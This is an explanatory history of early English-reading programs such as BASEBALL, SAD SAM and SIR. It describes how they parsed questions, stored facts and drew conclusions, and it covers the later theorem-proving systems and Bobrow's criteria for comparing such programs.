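# Early programs that read English: BASEBALL, STUDENT, PARRY and what they showed about machine understanding

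## What were the first programs that could read English?

Around 1960 a few researchers in the United States began to write computer programs that took in sentences of ordinary English and answered them. Most were question-answering systems, which gave the answer to a question, while a library's search system would have given a list of documents that might contain it. Programs that held a conversation came a little later. The field was still small in 1965, when Robert Simmons, of the System Development Corporation in Santa Monica, reviewed fifteen working systems in *Answering English Questions by Computer*.

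Six of the early programs became well known.

| Program | Author, place and date | Task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASEBALL | Bert Green, Alice Wolf, Carol Chomsky and Kenneth Laughery; Lincoln Laboratory, MIT; 1961 | Answer questions about one season of American League games | A question on punched cards | The matching facts in outline form, with YES or NO where the question called for it |
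| SAD SAM | Robert Lindsay; Carnegie Institute of Technology; early 1960s | Work out who is related to whom | Sentences in Basic English, a simplified English of about 1,500 words | A family tree in the computer's memory |
| SIR | Bertram Raphael; MIT; 1964 | Store simple facts and draw conclusions from them | Statements and questions, such as "How many fingers does John have?" | A reply, such as "The answer is 10" |
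| STUDENT | Daniel Bobrow; MIT; 1964 | Solve algebra word problems | A problem in words, for example: two consecutive numbers add up to 111, find them | The equations and the answer (55 and 56) |
| ELIZA | Joseph Weizenbaum; MIT; 1966 | Keep up a conversation, most famously in the manner of a psychotherapist | Whatever the person typed | A reply, often made out of the person's own words |
| PARRY | Kenneth Colby, with Sylvia Weber and Franklin Hilf; Stanford; 1971–72 | Imitate a paranoid patient in a psychiatric interview | The interviewer's questions | The "patient's" answers |

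None of the six was quite the first. In 1960 Anthony Phillips, a master's student at MIT, wrote a program that came to be called the Oracle. HOPL's *The Oracle*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of programming languages, reproduces Simmons's and Bobrow's accounts of it. The program reduced each sentence and the question to a subject, a verb, an object, a place and a time, then looked for a match. Given "The teacher reads books in the classroom" and asked where the teacher reads books, it printed "in the classroom". But the words had to be the same. Given "The teacher eats lunch at noon" and asked what the teacher does at twelve o'clock, it printed its only failure message, "The Oracle does not know".

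### Why anyone wanted to type English

In 1960, anyone who wanted a computer to do something had to write the instructions in a programming language or find someone who could. In *Baseball*, their 1961 paper on the program, Green, Wolf and colleagues wrote that business executives, military commanders and scientists would need to use computers without doing either. The game of baseball was practice material, with a small vocabulary, simple data and a subject everybody knew. The US Army, Navy and Air Force supported the laboratory.

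Bobrow's thesis on STUDENT, *Natural Language Input for a Computer Problem Solving System* (1964), argued at more length for computers that accept English. A good deal of information existed only in English, and such a computer could use it without a human translator. A person with a one-time question would not find it worthwhile to learn a special language first. Programming languages describe procedures, so even a trained user has to know how to solve a problem before writing anything down, whereas in English one can state the problem and leave the method to the machine. Bobrow's last and most ambitious reason was that language may be a prime factor in human intelligence, and a computer that could deal with it would be a big step toward artificial intelligence.

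In *SIR*, another MIT thesis of that year, Raphael (1964) made a related point about problems too vague to program. People can describe such problems to each other and make them more precise by talking. Raphael wanted to do the same with a computer, giving it incomplete information and letting it ask for more.

Some people had doubts, or at least saw how many difficulties remained. Frederick Thompson, of the California Institute of Technology, pointed out that we use English to talk about English. A questioner named Gorn raised much the same difficulty at a conference in 1965, after a talk on a dictionary program that Simmons was building with John Burger. He asked how the program would deal with the statement "'Word' is a word". According to the discussion printed in HOPL's *STUDENT* entry, Burger had no immediate answer.

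### Parsing, pattern matching and small subjects

Victor Yngve, who worked on machine translation at MIT, described a grammar as a list of a language's symbols and the rules for combining them. The basic obstacle was that people did not yet understand the rules of English well enough to instruct a machine in them (Yngve, 1958). The programs of the 1960s dealt with this problem in two ways. Both can be illustrated with the question "How many games did the Yankees play in July?"

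Parsing means working out a sentence's grammatical structure. BASEBALL's parsing routine marked "how many games" and "the Yankees" as noun phrases and "in July" as a prepositional phrase, then used the position of the verb to determine that the Yankees were the ones playing. Pattern matching skips most of this analysis. The programmer stores a template of fixed words and gaps, such as "How many A did B play in C?", and the program checks whether the sentence fits. If it does, the gaps now hold "games", "the Yankees" and "July", which the program can process without recognizing them as nouns. Templates are easy to write, but a sentence with the same meaning may not fit if it is worded differently, as in "In July, how many games did the Yankees play?" SIR and ELIZA both used templates, and SIR had about twenty.

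A program that reads English has to connect words to their meanings, and early researchers relied on a restricted domain, confining the program's vocabulary and knowledge to a single narrow subject. A person can play the piano or play Hamlet, and a Yankee may be anyone from New England, but a program that holds only baseball results can ignore those meanings. BASEBALL's dictionary could leave "play" with no meaning and define "who" as a request for the name of a team. Raphael, reviewing the program three years later, attributed much of its apparent intelligence to the narrow subject, which let simple, specially designed procedures handle what would otherwise have been very hard problems.

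### Where the answers came from

BASEBALL was a database system. Its builders had entered the season's results beforehand in a fixed structure, and only the questions were in English. By 1965 Simmons judged that such systems had moved from initial research into early development.

A text-based system looks for its answers in ordinary English text, which is much harder. Simmons's own group built one, SYNTHEX, that could work from a children's encyclopaedia. SYNTHEX first indexed every occurrence of every content word, such as "birds" or "worms" but not "the" or "of". The index took up about as much room as the text. Given the question "What do birds eat?", SYNTHEX pulled out the sentences that shared the most content words with the question, then compared their grammar with the question's. This comparison allowed it to accept "Worms are eaten by birds" as an answer and reject a sentence in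 which something ate the birds.

SAD SAM and SIR took in facts in English and converted them into a structure. Raphael, who wrote SIR, described such programs as differing in when they did the work of analysis. SYNTHEX stored the raw text and left all the grammatical analysis until somebody asked a question. SAD SAM immediately turned each sentence into part of a family tree, which made answers almost trivial to find but discarded everything unrelated to kinship. SIR was meant to fall between them, storing facts in a form general enough for many subjects but specific enough to help in finding an answer.

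Green and colleagues distinguished their program from document retrieval and machine translation, two neighbouring fields that were bigger and better known at the time. In document retrieval, a person gives each document index numbers describing its contents, and the machine finds the documents whose numbers match a request. Choosing the categories is difficult. BASEBALL's categories, such as month and score, were clear, but the program had much more to do once it had found the right data, such as counting games or checking that every team appeared. Machine translation also has to deal with grammar and ambiguity, but only as far as the translation requires. A translator into French can often copy "Boston" without deciding whether it means the city or the Red Sox, while BASEBALL had to decide before it could search.

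Raphael was less sure that translation could work with so little understanding. He thought word-for-word translation had disappointed researchers, even with grammatical analysis added, because human translators understand what a text says before translating it.

### Cards, terminals and lists

BASEBALL took questions on punched cards and printed its answers as outlines. Green and colleagues already looked forward to a keyboard connected directly to the machine, so that the computer could prompt the user to define a word missing from its dictionary. Time-sharing made such exchanges practical by switching a computer rapidly between many users at terminals, so that each could get a reply within seconds. Bobrow noted that a user of SYNTHEX, which ran on a time-shared computer, could change a question after seeing which sentences it retrieved. A few years later, Cordell Green (not the Green who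 worked on BASEBALL) and Raphael described two programs they had written and run from remote terminals in *The use of theorem-proving techniques in question-answering systems*. The simpler program answered its most difficult questions in a few seconds.

Memory was the tighter constraint. Eugene Charniak, who later wrote a calculus problem solver modeled on STUDENT, remarked that Bobrow had to fit everything into a 32K system on an IBM 7094, whereas his own program "wallows in the comparative luxury of 45K of memory". K here means thousands of machine words, which were 36 bits each on the 7094, so Bobrow had roughly 150 kilobytes for the language system, his program and its data, much less than one photograph takes up on a phone today. Simmons's dictionary program ran in 47K and could hold only two or three hundred English words, though he wanted at least five thousand.

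The programming languages mattered nearly as much. Computers had mostly handled numbers, stored in blocks of memory whose size the programmer fixed in advance. This works badly for sentences, because the programmer can't know how many words will come or how they will connect. List-processing languages solved this with linked lists, in which each item includes the memory address of the next, so the items can be stored anywhere and the list can grow as needed. An item can itself be a list. Raphael's example is a description of cats that pairs SOUND with MEW, and COLOR with a list of black, white, yellow and brown. A program can store facts as attributes and values like these, and a relation between two words as a link from one word's list to the other.

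Most of the early question-answering programs in the table were written in two of these languages. BASEBALL and SAD SAM used IPL-V (Information Processing Language), which left the programmer to keep track of what storage was in use. SIR and STUDENT used LISP, which did that automatically and allowed memorable names. A third language, COMIT, was designed for handling strings of English words. All three existed by 1960 (Wegner, 1976), so they became available almost exactly when people began to write the programs. Raphael thought SIR would have been almost impossible without such languages.

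### Turing's imitation game

The best-known proposal for judging machine intelligence also used typed conversation. The British mathematician Alan Turing made it in 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, and called it the imitation game. His paper contains two games, which Colby and Hilf (1973) separate in *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes*. In one, each judge in one group exchanges typed messages with a woman and with a man who pretends to be a woman, and has to say which is the woman. A second group of judges gets the same instructions, but a computer programmed to imitate a woman replaces the man. Nobody asks these judges to spot a machine, and Colby and Hilf assume that nobody tells them a machine is involved. If they go wrong as often as the judges who faced the man, the program imitates a woman as well as a man can.

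The other game, which comes later in Turing's paper, is what most people mean by the Turing test. The judge talks by teletype (a typewriter connected to a distant machine) with a man and with a computer, and has to say which is which. Colby and Hilf named this the machine question. When Colby's group tested PARRY, they played neither game as Turing had described it, because they thought neither met modern standards of experimental design. They did put a variation of the machine question to expert judges, but expected to learn little from it and said they had done it to satisfy the curiosity of their colleagues in artificial intelligence.

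## How did BASEBALL turn a question into a search?

Fredrick Frick, Oliver Selfridge and Gerald Dineen had the idea for BASEBALL. Green, Wolf, Chomsky and Laughery wrote it as a chain of six routines, each working on the output of the one before. The first four read the question, and the last two found and printed the answer. What passed between the two halves was a short list that Green and colleagues called the specification list, or spec list. For "Where did the Red Sox play on July 7?" it ran:

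```
Place = ?
Team  = Red Sox
Month = July
Day   = 7
```

Each line is an attribute-value pair (a named property and its value), and the question mark stands for the value the questioner wants. Green and colleagues described the list as a canonical expression for the meaning of the question. A canonical form is a single standard form for things that can look different, so "On July 7, where did the Red Sox play?" ought to produce the same four lines. The later routines used nothing else from the English question except a signal that marked yes-or-no questions.

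The program stored its facts in the same terms. The file held the American League's games for one season as a tree, with the months at the top, the places under each month, and the games under each place:

```
July
    Boston
        7th
            Game 96:   Red Sox 5, Yankees 3
        8th
            Game 101:  Red Sox 2, Yankees 6
    Chicago
        7th
            Game 97:   White Sox 4, Tigers 1
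```

The first Boston game comes from Green and colleagues' paper, and the other two are made up to show how the tree branches. The diagram leaves out the names of the attributes, so "July" stands for Month = July and "Boston" for Place = Boston. Each path from top to bottom contains everything the program held about one game. The file kept each team together with its own score, because a plain list of two teams and two scores would not show who scored what. The search routines did not depend on how the tree was arranged. They would accept a file organized by month and then place until July 31 and by place and then month afterwards, or one with no levels.

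### From words to phrases

The question arrived on punched cards, and the first routine turned it into a list of words. The second routine looked up each word in a dictionary, copied its definition and printed any word it failed to find. It then scanned for idioms and replaced each one with a single entry from a separate idiom dictionary. Green and colleagues used "idiom" to mean any run of neighbouring words that works as a unit, such as "how many".

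A definition gave the word's part of speech and, usually, a meaning in baseball terms. "Team" meant Team = (blank), "who" meant Team = ?, and "Red Sox" meant Team = Red Sox. For words like "winning" and "six", the meaning was a small subroutine that later altered the meaning of a neighbouring word.

The program then applied a grammar with fourteen parts of speech. Some words could belong to more than one. "Score", for example, can be a noun or a verb, so the program checked the whole question for another main verb. If it found none, it treated "score" as the verb, and otherwise as a noun. This crude rule worked because the program accepted only questions with a single clause. It would fail on "Did the team that won on July 7 score on July 8?", where "score" is a verb even though there is another main verb, "won".

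The program then bracketed the phrases, working backwards from the end of the question. This order suits English because a simple noun phrase usually ends with its noun. In the Red Sox question, the routine starts at "7", which can end a noun phrase, then adds "July" and reaches "on". A preposition cannot be part of a noun phrase, so the phrase must begin at "July". Because "on" comes directly before the noun phrase, the two form the prepositional phrase "on July 7". "Play" is a verb and stays outside the brackets. "Red Sox" ends another noun phrase, which begins at "the".

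BASEBALL's parsing method came from the University of Pennsylvania, where a group under the linguist Zellig Harris wrote a parsing program between June 1958 and July 1959. Joshi, a member of the group, wrote in the 1996 paper *A Parser from Antiquity* that Carol Chomsky joined the project slightly later and took the program to MIT, where it went into BASEBALL. The Pennsylvania program began with the same stages as BASEBALL, in the same order: dictionary lookup, idioms, parts of speech, and a right-to-left pass for noun phrases. It scanned in a fixed direction and always took the longest phrase it could, so it didn't have to follow up many alternative analyses. That mattered on a computer with a memory of 1,000 words. Harris's group ran it on about 25 sentences from a biochemistry paper, among other tests, and it produced only brackets. So BASEBALL's grammar had very little to do with baseball,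 and its knowledge of the subject was mainly in the dictionary.

After marking the phrases, the program looked for the subject and the object. If a noun phrase stood between two parts of the verb, it was the subject, and the first noun phrase in the question was the object. In "How many games did the Yankees play in July?", "the Yankees" stands between "did" and "play", so it is the subject and "how many games" is the object. If no noun phrase stood there, as in "Who beat the Yankees on July 4?", the first noun phrase, here "who", was the subject. The program ignored noun phrases inside prepositional phrases. If a preposition was separated from its noun, as in "Who did the Red Sox lose to on July 5?", the program first moved it back, giving "To who did the Red Sox lose on July 5?"

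BASEBALL treated a verb as passive if its last element was a main verb and the element before that was a form of "to be". It then marked the first noun phrase as the object and the phrase after "by" as the subject. In "Were the Yankees beaten by the Red Sox?", the Yankees would be the object and the Red Sox the subject. If a question had several phrases with "by", the program left the choice of subject to the next routine, which could use the phrases' meanings.

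### How the dictionary handled "beat" and "Boston"

That next routine, the content analysis, ran whatever subroutines the dictionary had attached to the words. The one for "beat" changed the subject and the object of the sentence. Before it ran, "Who beat the Yankees on July 4?" contained Team = ? and Team = Yankees, which does not distinguish the winner from the loser. Afterwards it contained:

```
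Team(winning) = ?
Team(losing)  = Yankees
```

The file did not list the winner of a game, so the program had to work that out from the scores. It treated "beat" as meaning only that the subject team had a higher score than the object team, which was enough for a file of final scores.

The dictionary gave "Boston" two meanings, Place = Boston and Team = Red Sox, and a subroutine chose between them by context, as it did for other city names. Green and colleagues did not print its rule in the 1961 paper, but by this stage the program could use the brackets and the grammatical roles. In "Who played in Boston on July 7?" the word follows "in", which suggests the place. In "Did Boston win on July 7?" it is the subject of "win", and only teams win games. The choice was also simpler because the American League had no more than one team in any city. If the National League had been included, "Chicago"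 could have meant the White Sox or the Cubs, and grammar could not have distinguished them.

Other subroutines acted on the noun in the same phrase. "Each team" became Team = each, "what team" became Team = ?, and "six games" became Game(number of) = 6. "What teams won 10 games in July?" became Team(winning) = ?, Game(number of) = 10 and Month = July. The routine then merged entries that described the same thing. In a question beginning "Who was the winning team", "who" produced Team = ? and "winning team" produced Team(winning) = (blank). Both refer to one team, so the program combined them into Team(winning) = ?.

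Finally, the program printed the spec list, which let the questioner catch a misreading. Green and colleagues recommended this check because the linguistic routines sometimes made errors without detecting them.

### One search, then two

The processor compared the spec list with every path in the file. A line of the list matched if the path had the same attribute with the same value, and a question mark or "each" matched any value. When every line matched, the processor copied the relevant pairs onto what Green and colleagues called the found list.

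Only one of the three games in the tree above matches the question "Where did the Red Sox play on July 7?" Game 96 has the month July, the day 7, and the Red Sox as one of its two teams. Its place can be anything, so all four lines match and the program adds Boston to the found list. Game 101 fails because it took place on the 8th, and game 97 because neither team is the Red Sox. The responder, the last of the six routines, then printed the found list as an outline.

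Sometimes the processor had to calculate a value before it could compare anything. The file did not list the home team for any game, for example, so the processor worked it out from the place and the two teams. It could also group results from many paths under one heading. For "Where did each team play in July?" the found list had one entry for each team, with all of that team's places underneath. For "In how many places did each team play in July?" the list also included a count of each team's places.

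"On how many days in July did eight teams play?" is harder. The spec list is:

```
Day(number of)  = ?
Month           = July
Team(number of) = 8
```

No game has "eight teams" anywhere on its path, since a game has two. The tree also splits by place before it splits by day, so the games of a single day lie scattered across several cities. The question contains another question that nobody typed, namely which teams played on each day, and the processor had to answer that first. It searched the season's file with this list:

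```
Day   = Each
Month = July
Team  = ?
```

The result was a list of the days in July, each with the teams that played on it. The processor counted the teams for each day and stored the count beside them. Then it searched again. This time it looked only through the list it had just made, and for something more specific:

```
Day             = ?
Month           = July
Team(number of) = 8
```

Suppose the first search found eight teams on July 7, six on July 8, eight on July 9, and no games on any other day. The second search would keep July 7 and July 9, and a final count would give the answer, 2. The American League had eight teams until 1961, so the question amounts to asking on how many days the whole league played.

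The program used the same method for the word "every". After a first search, the processor compared, for example, the teams it had found with a list of all the teams, and a second search kept only the entries where none was missing. This let the program handle the most complicated question in the paper, "Did every team play at least once in each park in each month?"

If a question had no question word, the responder printed YES above the matching facts, or NO if it found none. For other questions without a match, it printed NO DATA. Treating a missing fact as false is reasonable for a season's results because the file is complete, so if the Red Sox had played in Detroit on July 7, the game would be there. The same rule could give wrong answers in a program that held only some of the facts about its subject. Even BASEBALL could answer NO because it had misread the question, and the user could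 find the mistake only by checking the printed spec list.

### What one could not ask

Green and colleagues restricted the questions to keep the first version simple. A question could have only one clause and could not contain "and", "or" or "not", or words like "most" and "highest" that compare one thing with the rest. It also could not be about a sequence, as in "Did the Red Sox ever win six games in a row?" The search tested each path separately and then gathered and counted what matched. To find six wins in a row, it would have had to put the games in order and compare each with the next.

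BASEBALL's designers thought the restrictions mattered little, because a person could break a complicated question into simple ones. Someone who wanted to know which team won the most games in July could ask how many games each team won that month and pick out the largest number. This works, but the person has to do part of the reasoning. A short note on the program from Columbia University Libraries lists "Who has the most walks in the AL?" among the questions it answered. BASEBALL could not have answered that question, because it did not accept the word "most" and its file had no data on walks or individual players.

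Green and colleagues called the restrictions temporary and expected no important difficulty in adding "and", "or", "not" and the comparison words. Questions with several clauses also looked manageable if the questioner marked where each clause began and ended. The program would need a much more sophisticated grammar to find those boundaries itself.

BASEBALL's developers described ambiguity as a largely unsolved problem. Their example was "Did the Red Sox win most of their games in July?", for which they knew of five meanings, though they did not list them in the paper. At least three are easy to find. The question may ask whether the team won more than half of its July games, whether more than half of its wins that season came in July, or whether it won more games in July than in any other month. If a team won 14 of its 30 games in July, 70 games all season, and no more than 13 in any other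 month, the answer is no on the first two readings and yes on the third.

A better grammar would not remove this ambiguity, because the words and the facts are the same on each reading. Only what the person wanted to know differs, and that depends on a much larger context than the question itself. Green and colleagues proposed that the computer might answer every meaningful version or ask the questioner which one was intended. They thought letting the program ask questions back would probably be the most powerful improvement to it, because this would also help with unknown words and might train people to use the system.

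### Millions of questions

Green and colleagues claimed that BASEBALL could answer "millions of meaningful questions", even with all numbers limited to two digits. They defined the questions it could answer as any whose spec list consists of attribute-value pairs that the program recognizes, in any combination. Some combinations are nonsense, but the number of possible lists grows very quickly as pairs are added.

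A rough count supports the figure of millions. Consider lists that name a winning team, a losing team, a place, a month, a day and one score. With eight teams, there are 56 ways to choose the winner and the loser. There are also eight cities, about 183 days in a season from April to September, and 100 possible scores from 0 to 99. Multiplied together, these give about 8.2 million lists. Most would be pointless to ask about, since two teams hardly ever met in a third team's city and scores as high as 70 runs are unrealistic. But there are many other types of list, so "millions" is a fair description of the total.

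However, the number of possible spec lists is a poor measure of how well the program understood English. Nearly all of those questions differ only in the names and figures, so a program that can handle one can handle the rest. Users are more likely to have trouble with the wording. They may use a word missing from the dictionary or put the question in two clauses, and the number doesn't measure how often that would happen.

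The 1961 paper reports no trial in which people who had not built the program asked it whatever they liked, and it gives no error rate. It says only that the program "usually rejects questions it cannot handle", after which the person may rephrase. Bobrow's description of BASEBALL three years later, an extract of which appears on HOPL, gives no error rate either. He judged the vocabulary quite adequate for baseball statistics and the grammar very complete, and concluded that a user did not need to know how the program worked. In 1963 Wolf, Green and Chomsky published a longer account of more than 200 pages, *The baseball program*, which The Online Books Page lists among Lincoln Laboratory's publications.

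Trials with real users came later. Hirschman and Gaizauskas (2001), in *Natural language question answering*, report that in 1971 working geologists put questions to LUNAR, a program about the Apollo moon rocks, without being told how to phrase them. LUNAR answered 90% of the questions that fell within its subject. Tennant (1979), in *Experience with the Evaluation of Natural Language Question Answerers*, still argued that the field needed thorough and critical testing. He tested two question-answering programs and found that they covered too few of the concepts their users expected.

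BASEBALL had no trial like LUNAR's, so nobody can say how often it would have satisfied an outside user. It did show that, within a closed subject, a program can reduce the meaning of an English question to an exact search. Given a correct spec list and a correct file, the program can find the answer by matching and counting, without any further understanding of English. Forty years later, Hirschman and Gaizauskas still considered BASEBALL's treatment of the grammar and meaning of questions relatively sophisticated.

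The spec list is essentially a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, as Boyd-Graber points out in *The Cranfield Paradigm*, a textbook chapter on the history of question answering. In the Red Sox example, Place = ? is the SELECT, which names what one wants, and the other three lines are the WHERE, which gives the conditions. A person typing SQL has to learn the names of the attributes and the form of the query. BASEBALL spared its users that work for questions about one season. Its builders had designed most of the program to carry over to other subjects, such as voting records, but had not yet tried it on one. Boyd-Graber calls BASEBALL and its successors "small and brittle" and says they rarely worked, though they worked very well when they did.

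## How did SAD SAM and SIR draw conclusions from sentences?

BASEBALL answered questions from a file of results that its builders had entered in advance. Robert Lindsay's SAD SAM and Bertram Raphael's SIR took in their facts as English sentences, one at a time. This raised a problem that BASEBALL had mostly avoided. People leave out what a listener can work out, so the answer to a question may follow from several sentences without appearing in any of them. For example, if Tom is Mary's brother and Mary is Ann's mother, then Tom is Ann's uncle.

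A program can store sentences without being able to draw conclusions from them. Raphael described an earlier program by Bennett that accepted statements such as "Dog is always mammal" and "Mammal is always animal". When the user asked what is always animal, it printed only the second statement. It did not combine the two statements to conclude that a dog is also an animal.

### A family tree

HOPL's *SAD SAM* entry dates Lindsay's program to 1962 or 1963. Its first half, the Sentence Appraiser and Diagrammer, parsed a sentence of Basic English, and its second half, the Semantic Analyzing Machine, searched the result for family relationships. In Bobrow's example, the program read that Tom, Mary's brother, went to the store. It put Tom and Mary on a family tree as children of the same mother and father, and discarded the trip.

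If a later sentence mentioned that Mary was Ann's mother, the tree would look like this:

```
   (father) --- (mother)
            |
       -----------
       |         |
      Tom       Mary
                 |
                Ann
```

The tree includes the parents of Tom and Mary, even though nobody has named them, and they connect Tom to Ann. The path from Ann goes up to Mary, up again to Mary's parents and down to Tom. A man reached by two steps up and one step down is an uncle, so Tom is Ann's uncle. Bobrow pointed out that this calculation doesn't depend on how many sentences it took to build the path. If ten sentences had each supplied one link between two distant cousins, the program could still find their relationship by following the links. Lindsay did not deal with question answering in much detail.

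SAD SAM's method worked because family relationships form a tree. The tree had no place to store a fact such as Tom owing Mary money. Even within families, it built in some assumptions. The program gave a man described as Mary's brother both of her parents, which is wrong for a half-brother.

Raphael considered giving a program a different structure for each subject, such as trees for families and coordinates for positions in space. He expected this to cause tremendous organizational problems, so he chose one kind of structure for everything in SIR.

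### SIR's sentence forms

To concentrate on that structure, Raphael set aside most of the problem of reading English, which he regarded as separate from storing and using facts and beyond the scope of his thesis. SIR therefore did no parsing. It had a list of rules, each with four parts: a sentence form, the names of the gaps in it, a test for each gap, and an action.

SIR matched "A boy is a person" to a form with a gap on either side of "is", with "a boy" and "a person" in the gaps. The test checked that each gap held "a" or "an" followed by a single word, and passed that word on. The action then recorded that boys are a kind of person. SIR used the first rule on its list that fit. If none did, as with "Who is president of the United States?", it printed that it had not recognized the form. The tests seem to be why Raphael's sample conversations hyphenate "keypunch-operator" and "pair-of-red-suspenders"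 into single words.

Some sentence forms had two meanings. "Every boy is a person" is about a class and "The boy is a person" is about an individual, but they fit the same form, so the program used the first word to tell them apart. When it read "the boy" and had no boy on record, it created one with a name like G02840. When it had two on record, it printed both names and asked which one the user meant.

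The verb "to have" was harder, because it can mean having something as a part, as John has ten fingers, or owning it, as he has three marbles, and no word in the sentence shows which. SIR chose a meaning by checking the facts it had already stored. In one conversation the user typed "Each person has two hands" before SIR had any fact connecting hands with people, so it printed that the sentence was ambiguous and needed rewording. It accepted "There are two hands on each person". Later the user typed that every hand has five fingers. By then SIR had stored that a finger is part of a hand, so it took "has" to mean "has as parts" and printed that assumption.

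### Is a nostril part of a professor?

SIR stored its facts as attribute-value pairs on each word's own list, called a property list. Each fact went onto the lists of both words it connected, so a search could begin at either end. In one of Raphael's sample conversations the user typed four facts: a nose is part of a person, a nostril is part of a nose, a professor is a teacher, and a teacher is a person. With the names of the attributes shortened, the lists then held:

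```
NOSTRIL     part of: NOSE
NOSE        part of: PERSON      has part: NOSTRIL
PERSON      has part: NOSE       includes: TEACHER
TEACHER     kind of: PERSON      includes: PROFESSOR
PROFESSOR   kind of: TEACHER
```

The user then asked whether a nostril is part of a professor, though no sentence had mentioned both. The search program started at NOSTRIL and followed the "part of" links to NOSE and then to PERSON. For each of these words, it checked whether a professor is a kind of that thing by following the "kind of" links from PROFESSOR. Those links lead to TEACHER and PERSON, so the check failed for NOSE but succeeded for PERSON, and SIR printed YES.

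SIR could also answer SOMETIMES. The user added that a person is a living creature, then asked whether a nostril is part of a living creature. SIR printed SOMETIMES because the links ran from PERSON up to LIVING-CREATURE but not back, so only some living creatures were known to be people. When SIR found no chain, it usually printed that it had insufficient information, as it did when asked whether a monkey is a keypunch operator. BASEBALL could treat a missing fact as false, but SIR could not, because it held only what the user had typed.

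The chain of links does not always give a correct conclusion. Raphael's thesis defines the first stored fact as meaning that every nose is part of some person, but the conclusion about professors requires that every person has a nose. The English sentence "A nose is part of a person" can suggest either, and SIR had one kind of link for both. This does no harm with noses, but suppose a user typed that a horn is part of an animal and that a cat is an animal. Every horn does belong to some animal, but the same search would answer that a horn is part of a cat.

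SIR could also store numbers on its links. In the conversation about John's fingers, it had stored that a person has two hands, that a finger is part of a hand, that John is a boy, and that every boy is a person. It found the chain from John to his fingers, but the number of fingers per hand was missing, so it printed a request for it. Once the user had supplied the number, SIR multiplied two by five. Raphael made it a principle that SIR should always explain a failure. This was easier than he expected, because any one search could fail for only a few reasons. The explanations also helped him find his own programming errors.

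### A program for each relation

Raphael began SIR with the relation of one class inside another, then added parts and wholes, the number of parts, membership of a class, left-to-right position, and ownership. He could not treat these relations all alike, because they follow different rules. If a nostril is part of a nose and a nose is part of a person, a nostril is part of a person. But if a chair is just to the left of a lamp and the lamp is just to the left of a table, the chair is not just to the left of the table, because only one thing can be. When a user typed that a boy was just to the left of the table and then that a lamp was, SIR rejected the second statement as impossible.

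Raphael wrote these rules into the search programs, and each relation needed its own programs. Questions about parts took three: one for two classes (nostrils and professors), one for a class and an individual (whether Buzz, a coffee-house customer, has a beard), and one for a particular object and a class. Some searches also depended on others. To find out whether Vernon owned a slide rule, the ownership search had to use the class searches to go from Vernon to "tech-man" and then to "engineering-student", where it could use the fact that every engineering student owns one. When Raphael added a relation, he sometimes had to rewrite the programs for the old ones. Green and Raphael wrote in 1968 that SIR had become extremely difficult to expand, since a new type of question could mean reprogramming major portions of it.

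### Bobrow's four criteria

In 1964, when SIR was new, Bobrow chose four criteria for comparing such programs with each other and with his own program, STUDENT.

The extent of a program's understanding has three aspects. Syntactic understanding is how complicated a sentence the program can handle. Semantic understanding depends on which relationships it extracts from a sentence and stores. Deductive understanding is its ability to give answers that nobody has stated.

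Ease of extension is how much work it takes to widen any of these abilities. At best, one could do it by talking to the program in English, and at worst, one would have to reprogram all of it.

Bobrow also asked how much users must know about the program's internal structure. Ideally they need to know nothing about it, but with a poor system they may have to know it thoroughly just to type a suitable sentence.

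His last criterion was interaction, on a scale from programs that report failure without giving a cause up to programs that ask the user for help and accept suggestions.

The table summarizes how he described the three programs.

| Criterion | BASEBALL | SAD SAM | SIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding: syntactic | Single-clause questions, without "and" or "or"; facts not in English | Basic English, with a simplified grammar | About 20 fixed sentence forms |
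| Understanding: semantic | Dates, places, teams and scores | Family relationships | Classes, parts, position, ownership |
| Understanding: deductive | Counting and combining separate games | Any relationship that the tree implies | Any answer that the links imply |
| Ease of extension | Extensive reprogramming | Reprogramming | Reprogramming, but new sentence forms are much easier to add than new relations |
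| Knowledge of internals | None | None, for family questions in Basic English | None, within the fixed forms |
| Interaction | None | None | Asks for missing facts |

SAD SAM could read the least restricted English of the programs that accepted facts, but it stored the least of what it read. SIR stored facts about many subjects but could read only sentences that matched its set patterns.

Bobrow's rating of SIR on internal knowledge is generous. A user did not need to know about property lists, but one who typed "Each person has two hands" had to find a wording that SIR would accept, and the program's reply did not show which wording would work. His entry for BASEBALL on interaction is a little harsh, since the program printed the specification list, which let the user check how it had interpreted the question.

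### Logic instead of special programs

All three programs were hard to extend. One remedy was to store the rules about relations with the facts, as statements that a user could type, and have a single general program draw the conclusions. John McCarthy had proposed something like this in 1958 under the name Advice Taker. For his 1964 Harvard thesis, Fischer Black wrote a program that could solve all of McCarthy's Advice Taker problems. Bobrow thought Black's program could be adapted to accept a very limited subset of English. He judged its deductive power equivalent to the propositional calculus, the part of logic that joins whole statements with words like "and", "or" and "if".

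Green and Raphael used first-order logic, which can also express "every" and "some". Their first program, QA1, kept SIR's property lists but stored general rules on them alongside the facts. It could not answer "How many hands does John have?" or "Is there a person who is not a boy?" So they abandoned it and built QA2 around a theorem prover, a program that searches for a proof of a given statement. The user's facts served as the axioms, and each question became a theorem to prove. Here are two facts, with the logical notation put into words:

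```
John is a boy.
For every x, if x is a boy, then x is a person.
```

The question was whether any person exists. QA2 used a method called resolution, which J. A. Robinson had published in 1965. It begins by assuming the opposite of what one wants to prove, here that nothing is a person. Since every boy is a person, this implies that nothing is a boy. But John is a boy, so the assumption must be false and at least one person exists. QA2 kept track of the value of x that led to the contradiction, so it printed "YES WHEN X = JOHN".

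The same steps would work for parts, positions or ownership as well as for boys and people, provided somebody typed in the rules. But QA2 had no rules of its own, not even those built into SIR's programs. It had the facts that John was human, that a human has two arms and that an arm has one hand, but when asked about John's hands, it found no proof. Green and Raphael then typed in a general rule about parts: if a thing has m parts of one kind, and each of those has n parts of another kind, the thing has m times n parts of the second kind. QA2 then found the answer, which it printed as "TIMES(2, 1)" because it could not yet do the multiplication.

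The rule also had to specify what "every" applied to. "Every human has two arms" and "every arm belongs to a human" are logically different statements, so a careful user would not make SIR's mistake about the cat and the horn.

### What generality cost

A theorem prover has to search for the contradiction, and most combinations of facts lead nowhere. Green and Raphael measured the effort by the number of clauses, or intermediate statements, that QA2 generated. It generated 5 for the question about whether any person exists, 27 for the one about John's hands, and 92 to find a person who is not a boy (the answer was Judy), although the finished proof for that last question contained only 11. Three questions are too few to show how fast the effort grows, but they show how much of the work could be wasted even when the program held only a few simple facts.

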